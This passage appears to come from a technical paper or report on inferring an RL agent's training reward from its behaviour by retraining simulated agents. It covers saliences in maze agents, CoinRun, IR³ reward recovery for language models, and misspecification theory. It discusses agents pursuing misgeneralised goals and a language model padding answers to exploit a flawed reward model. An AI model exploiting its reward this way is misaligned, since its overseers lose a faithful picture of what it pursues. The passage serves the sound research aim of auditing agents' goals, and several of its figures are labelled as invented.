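Unequal salience can mislead an observer. Suppose that shape has salience 2 and colour has salience 1, and that an agent trains on a red cross. The squared length in the denominator is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. A red ring, which matches only in colour, gets $1^2/5$ of the full value, and a blue cross, which matches only in shape, gets $2^2/5$. The blue cross is worth four times as much as the red ring, although shape is only twice as salient as colour. The effect is squared because salience affects both how much $w$ changes and how much that change adds to an object's value.

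Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the agent trained on a red cross or a black one, and offers it a choice between a blue cross and a red ring. The table gives the predictions with the fitted $\tau$, counting only episodes in which the agent reaches the cross or the ring.

| Training goal | Assumed salience | Value of blue cross | Value of red ring | Chooses blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
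| Red cross | Shape 2, colour 1 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Black cross | Shape 2, colour 1 | 1.15 | 0 | 76% |
| Red cross | Equal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 50% |
| Black cross | Equal | 0.72 | 0 | 67% |

The agent was trained on the red cross but picks the blue cross in 70 of 100 episodes. With the right saliences, the Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favour of the red cross. An observer who assumes equal salience gets a factor of about 3,000 in favour of the black cross. That observer wrongly concludes that the agent has no interest in red, and would become more certain of this with more episodes.

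Brown and Young's fitted saliences are more complicated than this example. Crosses were by far the strongest feature and black one of the weakest, and training on one feature could raise or lower the value of another. If we put their fitted numbers into the formula and start from zero, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross about 2.5 times as much as a red ring. With the same numbers, an agent trained on a red diamond values a red ring slightly more than a blue diamond. The red-diamond result agrees in direction with what they observed, since that agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

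Shape was stronger than colour on average in these mazes, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line chose by colour 89% of the time. The studies used different networks, images and lengths of training, and neither tested which difference is responsible. A thin diagonal line may be a weak shape, as the diamond was. An observer can't rely on a preference for shape or colour found in one study when making inferences about another agent.

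Retraining avoids this problem, which is an advantage over a behavioural model written by hand. A new agent with the same kind of network, trained on the same kind of images, should favour the same features, so the observer doesn't need to know the saliences.

### Running the model backwards

An observer could also use latent policy gradients to infer training from behaviour:

1. List the candidate pipelines, such as every sequence of one or two goals, and give each a prior.
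2. Simulate the ten numbers for each pipeline and predict how often the agent reaches each object in the test environments.
3. Compare the predictions with the target agent's choices, and multiply the resulting likelihood by the prior.

Each simulation takes a few hundred steps of arithmetic on ten numbers rather than millions of steps in a maze, so the observer could consider thousands of pipelines. Brown and Young use the model only in the forward direction, but they have published their code and data. Someone could use held-out agents to check how often the inference identifies the true pipeline, without training anything new.

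The model is accurate enough to make this worth trying. When fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.03% when the comparison ignored episodes that reached neither object. The second figure is the better measure of how well it captures preferences between objects. Its average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151 nats, compared with 0.368 for guessing and 0.204 for a version that uses only the last stage of training. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also did much better than guessing at predicting agents trained in two.

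That error would still cause problems in the third step. Each agent has 27,600 test episodes, so if one pipeline fits better than another by just 0.001 nats per episode, the Bayes factor in its favor is about a trillion. Differences that small would mostly reflect flaws in the model. A safer rule would accept every pipeline whose error is no larger than the model's usual error for true pipelines, which can be measured on the held-out agents.

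Some pipelines will be impossible to tell apart. If two goals share no feature, and features don't affect one another, the formula gives the same $w$ whichever goal came first, so the Bayes factor between the two orders is exactly 1. Brown and Young also found no strong effect of order for goals without a shared feature. Even over all the pipelines, a version of the model that ignores order had an error of 0.153, only slightly higher than the full model's.

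With only one seed per agent, it is unclear how much of the 0.151 error comes from the model's simplifications and how much from chance in training. Part of it comes from treating an object's value as the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. The best possible model of that kind, fitted directly to each agent's choices, still had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 for a model with a separate value for every object. The collection also covers only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, so an observer who wanted a similar shortcut for CoinRun would first have to train a comparable collection of CoinRun agents.

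Running the model backwards would be more useful to an auditor checking an agent's training history than to someone who only wants to know what the agent pursues. That person can use scores fitted to the agent's own choices, which describe its preferences more accurately than any prediction from its training.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses. These scores can be flawed. For example, a reward model may score long answers too highly, and the language model then learns to pad. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reward from the behaviour of language models they had trained with five known reward models.

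Their method compares a model's responses before and after this training. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, so responses that became more common must have scored well. A new network receives one response from the trained model among several from the untrained one and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. These scores are the recovered reward. Their rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the reward model, and they ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true reward in 84% to 88% of cases.

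Beigi and colleagues used retraining only to check a reward they had already inferred. They retrained the original model on the recovered reward, with the same settings, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the target model, which was trained on the true reward. The retrained model won 45.8% to 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no preference. In a comparison of methods, it achieved about 94% of the original gain in true reward. Similar scores don't guarantee similar behaviour, however, and the retrained model's responses matched the target model's less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the model before any training.

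This experiment has a known answer, but unlike in CoinRun, recovering the reward also explains the behaviour. A model that pads its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher earns a high reward for the padding. The CoinRun agent earns a low reward when it runs past coins, and its reward doesn't explain why it does so. Langosco and colleagues use the same contrast to separate a badly specified reward from goal misgeneralisation.

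The five reward models could still support a small trial of retraining-based inference, with several new language models trained on each. To test whether the method can recover a misgeneralised goal, and not just the training reward, the experimenter would need a language model that had learned to pursue something its reward model does not favour.

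## When the simulated training or the list of candidates is wrong

The agents described so far come with a record of their training. An observer studying somebody else's agent may have to guess its network, settings and levels, and may not know about an earlier stage of training. Brown and Young point out that frontier AI systems typically go through several stages, including pre-training, fine-tuning and more than one kind of reinforcement learning. If the observer guesses wrong, the new agents will differ from the target for reasons unrelated to the reward. The target's real goal may also be missing from the list of candidates. Both are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the process the observer assumes and the one that produced the behaviour.

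### Wrong assumptions about training

With long recordings, the Bayes factor in favour of the end reward approaches $r/q$, where $r$ is the share of end-trained agents that behave like the target and $q$ is the share of coin-trained agents that do. A wrong setting affects the verdict by changing these shares. Nobody appears to have measured these effects for CoinRun, so they are derived here from the ratio, and rates without a named source are invented. The new agents train on randomised levels unless stated otherwise.

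Suppose the observer gives the new agents memory but the target has none. Coin-trained agents with memory might go back in 70% of levels for a coin that has left the screen, while end-seekers might do so in 2%. If the target is a coin-seeker without memory, it might do so in 10%, by luck. That is much closer to 2% than to 70%, so the observer would wrongly conclude that its goal is to reach the end of the level. The standard CoinRun agent has no memory either, but it ignores even the coins it can see, so the observer would reach the right conclusion about it despite the same mistake. An observer who tested the method only on that agent would never notice the problem.

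The discount factor probably matters little in CoinRun, where an agent has only one reward to pursue. It matters more for the agent that collects useless keys. A 50-step detour for a key lowers the value of a later chest by about 5% with a discount factor of 0.999, and by about 40% with 0.99. Agents trained on the chest reward with 0.99 should therefore collect fewer spare keys than the target, which makes a verdict of a reward for keys more likely. A larger bonus for unpredictable actions would make both groups of new agents clumsier, so fewer of them would match the target and the verdict would be based on fewer runs.

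If the new agents train for too short a time, many of the coin-trained agents may still run past coins. This raises $q$ and moves the estimate for the standard agent closer to even odds. Training the new agents for much longer than the target can make an unskilled coin-seeker look like an end-seeker. If fully trained coin-seekers took 95% of coins and end-seekers took 55.5%, an observer who compared only these rates would place the briefly trained ACE agent, at 71.7%, closer to the end-seekers.

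An unknown earlier stage of training can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the target trained mostly on original levels, then briefly on randomised ones, with the coin reward throughout. Because early goals can persist, it may still run past coins. If the observer leaves out the first stage, perhaps 5% of coin-trained agents and 90% of end-trained agents match the target, a factor of 18 in favour of the end reward. With the first stage included, 60% of coin-trained agents might match, and the factor would be only 1.5. The observer who left it out would still predict correctly where the agent goes, but would be far too confident about which reward trained it.

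Assuming the wrong share of randomised levels can have the same effect. If the target trained only on original levels, the two rewards tie and the correct Bayes factor for the training reward is 1. An observer who believed that 2% of the levels were randomised might find $q$ = 0.3 and report a factor of 3 for the end reward. An observer who leaves out randomised levels that the target did train on always gets a factor of 1 and loses real evidence. An observer who is asking about the agent's goal, however, uses randomised levels on purpose.

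### A goal that is not on the list

A posterior compares only the candidates on the list. Suppose the observer builds levels where the coin is in a side branch, the way to the end turns back to the left, and the path to the right is a dead end. New agents trained on three rewards behave as follows (the figures are again invented).

| Reward in training | Takes the coin | Reaches the end | Stays in the dead end |
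|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| End of the level | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Moving right | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The target plays ten of these levels and stays in the dead end every time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all agents trained on the same reward behave alike, so the likelihoods multiply across levels. The candidates start with equal priors.

| Candidate | Probability of ten dead ends | Posterior with all three | Posterior without "move right" |
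|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.0000000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| End of the level | 0.0000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Moving right | 0.35 | Above 0.999999 | Not on the list |

If "move right" is missing from the list of candidates, the observer becomes almost certain that the goal is the end of the level, even though an agent trained on that reward would stay in all ten dead ends only about once in ten million attempts. The posterior is high because an agent trained on the coin would stay in them even more rarely, and testing more levels would raise the posterior further.

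The observer can catch this error by checking absolute fit, meaning whether any candidate reproduces the behaviour at all. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests plotting the summary statistics of the simulated data and seeing whether the real data fall within their range. If end-trained agents stay in the dead end in 10% to 30% of levels, and coin-trained agents even less often, a target agent that stays there in every level is outside the range.

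The guide warns that this simple check may miss subtler discrepancies. For example, an agent that takes half the coins could fall between the coin-seekers and the end-seekers, within the overall range but unlike any simulated agent. A more thorough check is to fit a density model to the simulated data and see whether the real data has an exceptionally low likelihood under it. The observer can run both checks before inferring anything.

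The number of new agents limits how much such a check can prove. If the target came from the same population as 30 end-trained agents, it would have the highest dead-end rate of the 31 about 3% of the time, so ranks alone can't give stronger evidence of a poor fit than that. A large gap between the target and all the others is more convincing, but to turn the gap into a probability, the observer has to assume how the rates vary between training runs.

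The observer can also add the "matches neither" answer from the control tests as a candidate that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. In the example, ten dead ends are about 165 times as likely under this candidate as under the end reward, so with equal priors its posterior is about 0.99. The even split is arbitrary, and a different split would change the posterior.

Some methods of inference make a poor fit harder to see. In approximate Bayesian computation, an observer who keeps widening the tolerance will eventually accept some new agents, so the observer should report the smallest discrepancy alongside the posterior. According to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), neural networks that learn to infer the posterior directly extrapolate poorly when the real data contain patterns missing from the simulations, and can then be overconfident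 or biased.

A candidate goal can fit well even when the list is incomplete. If the list left out "move right", for example, agents trained to reach the end would still reproduce the target's behaviour well in ordinary randomised levels with a solid end wall, and the omission would go unnoticed. A poor fit could come from either a missing goal or a wrong network, so it doesn't show which is at fault.

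### Which errors the theory tolerates

Skalse and Abate give an exact account of when an observer can use the wrong behavioural model and still infer a suitable reward. Let $f$ be the assumed link from rewards to behaviour and $g$ the real one. The agent has the true reward $R^{*}$, the observer sees $g(R^{*})$, and the inference settles on some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^{*})$. The theory mainly concerns the limit of unlimited data. Let $P$ sort reward functions into groups that are interchangeable for the observer's purpose, for example because they have the same optimal policies. Then $f$ is $P$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if:

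1. whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are in the same group
2. every output that $g$ can produce is also a possible output of $f$
3. whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two rewards are in the same group
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The third condition is that the model has to work when it is correct. This excludes models that get the right answer only because their blind spots happen to match the error.

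Skalse and Abate then work out which errors the three most common behavioural models tolerate.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
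| The agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomising | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

None of the three models is robust to even a tiny error in the rules by which actions lead to new states. The same is true of the discount factor $\gamma$, provided that actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate also measure how far the inferred reward could be from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that with either error, however small, no bound below 0.5 is possible. For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Shaping with the agent's own $\gamma$ doesn't change its behaviour, so the observer can't tell the shaped reward from the original. With a different $\gamma$, the two rewards can favour very different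 policies.

These results describe the worst case over all reward functions, so they may not apply to a short list of candidates. Skalse and Abate note that the argument about the discount factor no longer applies if no two candidate rewards differ only by shaping. The coin and end rewards meet this condition on randomised levels, because they lead to different optimal policies there. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a slightly wrong discount factor would cause a large error when an observer chooses between them.

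The definitions also cover a model made of training runs, because $f$ may map a reward to any object, including a probability distribution over trained networks. The general results still apply to such a model, and Skalse and Abate show that they also hold for restricted lists of rewards. The results in the table don't carry over, because they concern particular formulas that trained networks don't necessarily follow.

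One of those results is that no assumed model is robust to misspecification with the real process $g$ if $g$ gives the same behaviour for two rewards in different groups. Training on the original levels is such a process, because the coin and end rewards produce identical networks. So no other simulated training, including training on randomised levels, is guaranteed to recover the reward that trained the CoinRun agent. Such training may still identify where the agent goes.

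With only two candidates, the definition is too strict to be useful. If $f$ separates the coin and end rewards, it has exactly two outputs, and the first two conditions require $g$ to match $f$ on both. Then $f$ and $g$ are the same, which violates the fourth condition, so the definition tolerates no error. In practice, the observer picks the nearest candidate and doesn't require an exact match. A typical target will still be nearest to the right group if the wrong setting shifts each group's average rate by less than half the true gap between the groups. If coin-seekers take 95% of coins and end-seekers take 55.5%, each average can shift by almost 20 percentage points. If coin-seekers take only 71.7%, as the ACE agent did, the limit is about 8.

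Skalse and Abate have a similar result for small changes in an agent's policy. A behavioural model is robust to these changes if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model has this property when every reward function is a candidate. A model can have it when the list of candidates is short, if the observer tests the agents on levels where the candidates lead to clearly different behaviour.

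### Inferring rewards from simulated learners

Giles and Chan (2020) measured what an observer loses by assuming the wrong kind of learner in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. Their agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4 points. This gave 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior of 4%. Agents sometimes slipped sideways instead of moving in their chosen direction.

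Each learner started with a table of estimated returns, all set to zero, and updated it after every episode. The observer watched the learning from the beginning and kept one simulated learner for each candidate reward. After each episode, the observer calculated the rewards the agent would have received under each candidate, used them to update that candidate's simulated learner, and checked how well each simulated learner predicted the next episode. An observer of the CoinRun agent can't do this, because only the finished agent is available.

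Giles and Chan ran 150 experiments for each kind of mistake. When the agent was learning by Q-learning but the observer assumed a fixed policy, the observer gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% prior after 181 episodes. The early episodes were the most misleading, and inference improved as the agent's behavior settled. The results were about as bad when the agent had a fixed policy but the observer assumed Q-learning.

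Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm. Some of the learners had a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much an update relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on the current estimates. When the true $\lambda$ was 0.5, the true reward got a probability of at least 20% for any assumed $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches gave results as bad as ignoring the learning.

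This supports the idea behind retraining, that a roughly correct model of learning can be much better than none. But $\lambda$ is a single number in a small table-based learner. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the assumed network is wrong, or when training leaves an agent with the wrong goal.

Giles and Chan also found that watching an agent learn can reveal differences between rewards that can't be seen in its finished policy. They shaped a reward in three ways so that an agent with a fixed policy behaved identically under all four versions, which meant that watching it gave no information about the reward. But after watching a learner for 500 episodes, with $\beta$ set to 5, the observer was almost certain of the right version. The same approach wouldn't separate the coin and end rewards on the original levels, because there, unlike the shaped rewards, they are equal at every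 step.

### Correcting a wrong simulator

Statisticians who work with simulators usually call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes that by this definition realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) mentions a more practical definition, that a model is misspecified if we aren't happy to treat it as correct. This second definition suits retraining better, because new agents will never match a target exactly.

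*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) reviews three ways to make inference less sensitive to such errors. One is to use robust summary statistics, which leave out what the simulator gets wrong. For example, an observer who doesn't know whether the target has memory could ignore whether it returns for coins that have left the screen. Another is generalised Bayesian inference, which changes how strongly the data count. One common form raises the likelihood to a power below one. A power of a half would reduce a Bayes factor of 18 to about 4.2. This makes the conclusion more cautious, but a Bayes factor that favoured the wrong hypothesis would still favour it.

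The remaining approach is to model the simulator's errors. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) does this by assuming that the real process differs from the simulator by some corruption that does not change what the parameters mean. That assumption is risky here. A flexible error model could treat running past coins as a corrupted form of coin-seeking and wrongly change the inferred goal to the coin. It would then discard the behaviour that shows the agent has learned the wrong goal.

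Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, instead infer which parameter brings the model closest to the real process, with guarantees that hold even if the model is wrong. They also test absolute fit, which matters for a short list of rewards. In the dead-end levels, if "move right" is missing from the list, "the end of the level" is the closest candidate but still describes the agent poorly.

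Outside information, such as text, can help to show what is wrong with the simulator. *MA-SBI* (2026) uses it for this purpose and leaves the inference itself to the simulator. It rejects outside information that directly predicts the simulated data. For a trained agent, a developer's note that the network has memory would be suitable, but a note that the agent skips coins would not, because it reports the behaviour that the observer is trying to explain.

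If no such record exists, the observer can treat the training settings as unknowns. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, did this for simulators of robots. They inferred a probability distribution over the simulator's unknown settings from recorded movements. Policies trained with settings drawn from that distribution were more robust than policies trained with settings drawn from the prior. The same idea applied to retraining would give

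$$P(\tau \mid R) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(\tau \mid \pi_{R,h_m,\omega_m})$$

where $h_m$ is a set of training settings drawn at random for each run, and $\omega_m$ is the seed. This takes no more runs than before, but the runs now have to cover the variation between settings as well as between seeds.

The original levels could help narrow down the settings. If the target trained only on them, its behaviour there cannot reveal which of the two rewards it had, but may reveal whether it has memory or how long it trained. For this step, the observer would need to train agents on only one of the rewards, because the other would produce the same networks. Inferring the settings from the randomised levels would be riskier, because an unusual setting and an unusual reward could explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning a reward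 and a behavioural model together from the same data always allows some degenerate solutions.

Better predictions of the target's behavior don't guarantee a better verdict on its goal. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) says that researchers still lack methods for turning gains in predictive accuracy into a better posterior. In CoinRun, an observer could adjust the simulated training until the new agents timed their jumps exactly as the target does, and still learn nothing more about whether the target is pursuing the coin.

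### Training runs or an idealised model

The main argument for training runs is that they share the target's biases, including its limited view and the bad habits it can pick up from its levels. An observer would have to know about these biases in advance to add them to an idealised model.

The argument against training runs is that they require more assumptions. An idealised model needs the rules of the environment, a discount factor and a figure for how reliable the agent is. A model made of training runs also needs the network, the learning algorithm with all its settings, the levels and how training samples them, the length and order of the stages, and a rule for ending an episode under each candidate reward. Any of these could be wrong, and fixing a mistake can take another 1,800 processor hours. The idealised model's assumption of Boltzmann rationality also tolerates a wrong $\beta$.

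But leaving training out of the model means assuming that training had no effect on the agent beyond its reward, which is false for a misgeneralised agent. Giles and Chan's results suggest that this can be worse than getting a detail of the training wrong. Retraining is therefore the better choice when the target's training is well documented. When it isn't, an observer should vary the uncertain settings and compare the results with those from an idealised model. If the two disagree, that is a reason to look at the individual levels before trusting either.

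### Testing one wrong setting at a time

An experimenter could measure these effects by repeating the CoinRun inference with one deliberate mistake at a time. In the correct version, the new agents would have no memory and would train for 200 million steps, all on randomised levels, with a discount factor of 0.999. The test needs two targets, the standard misgeneralised agent and a coin-seeker trained on randomised levels. The predictions in the table follow from the arguments above, and nobody has tested them.

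| Deliberate mistake | Verdict on the misgeneralised agent | Verdict on the coin-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| New agents have memory | The end | May change to the end |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | The end | The coin |
| 50 million steps | Closer to even odds | The coin, with fewer matches |
| First half of training on original levels | Closer to even odds | The coin, with fewer matches |
| Only 2% of levels randomised | Closer to even odds | The coin, with fewer matches |

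Training 30 agents on each reward for the correct version and the five mistakes would take about 9,450 processor hours, if networks with memory train as fast as the others. It would take less computation to keep one correct set of new agents and train the targets with the unusual settings instead. The new agents would take 1,800 hours, and ten coin-trained targets for each of the five settings would add 1,275. But the two designs aren't equivalent. If the target is a coin-seeker with memory and the new agents have none, it would go back for coins more often than any of them, so it would fit poorly but still be closest to the coin-trained group. If the new agents have memory and the target doesn't, the comparison can give the wrong answer.

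For each mistake, the experimenter should record both the Bayes factor and the absolute fit. The most worrying result would be a Bayes factor that strongly favors the wrong candidate when the new agents also fit the target well, because an observer who didn't know the true settings would see no sign of the error.

Mistakes may also combine. Shorter training and a small share of randomised levels might each leave most coin-trained agents seeking coins, but together cause most of them to run past the coin. Testing all ten pairs of mistakes in CoinRun would take a lot of computing time, so it makes sense to start with small mazes like those of Brown and Young. At the speed assumed earlier, testing the correct version, the five single mistakes and the ten pairs in these mazes would take about 430 hours. The mistake about memory would still need to be tested in CoinRun, where the coin can leave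 the agent's view.
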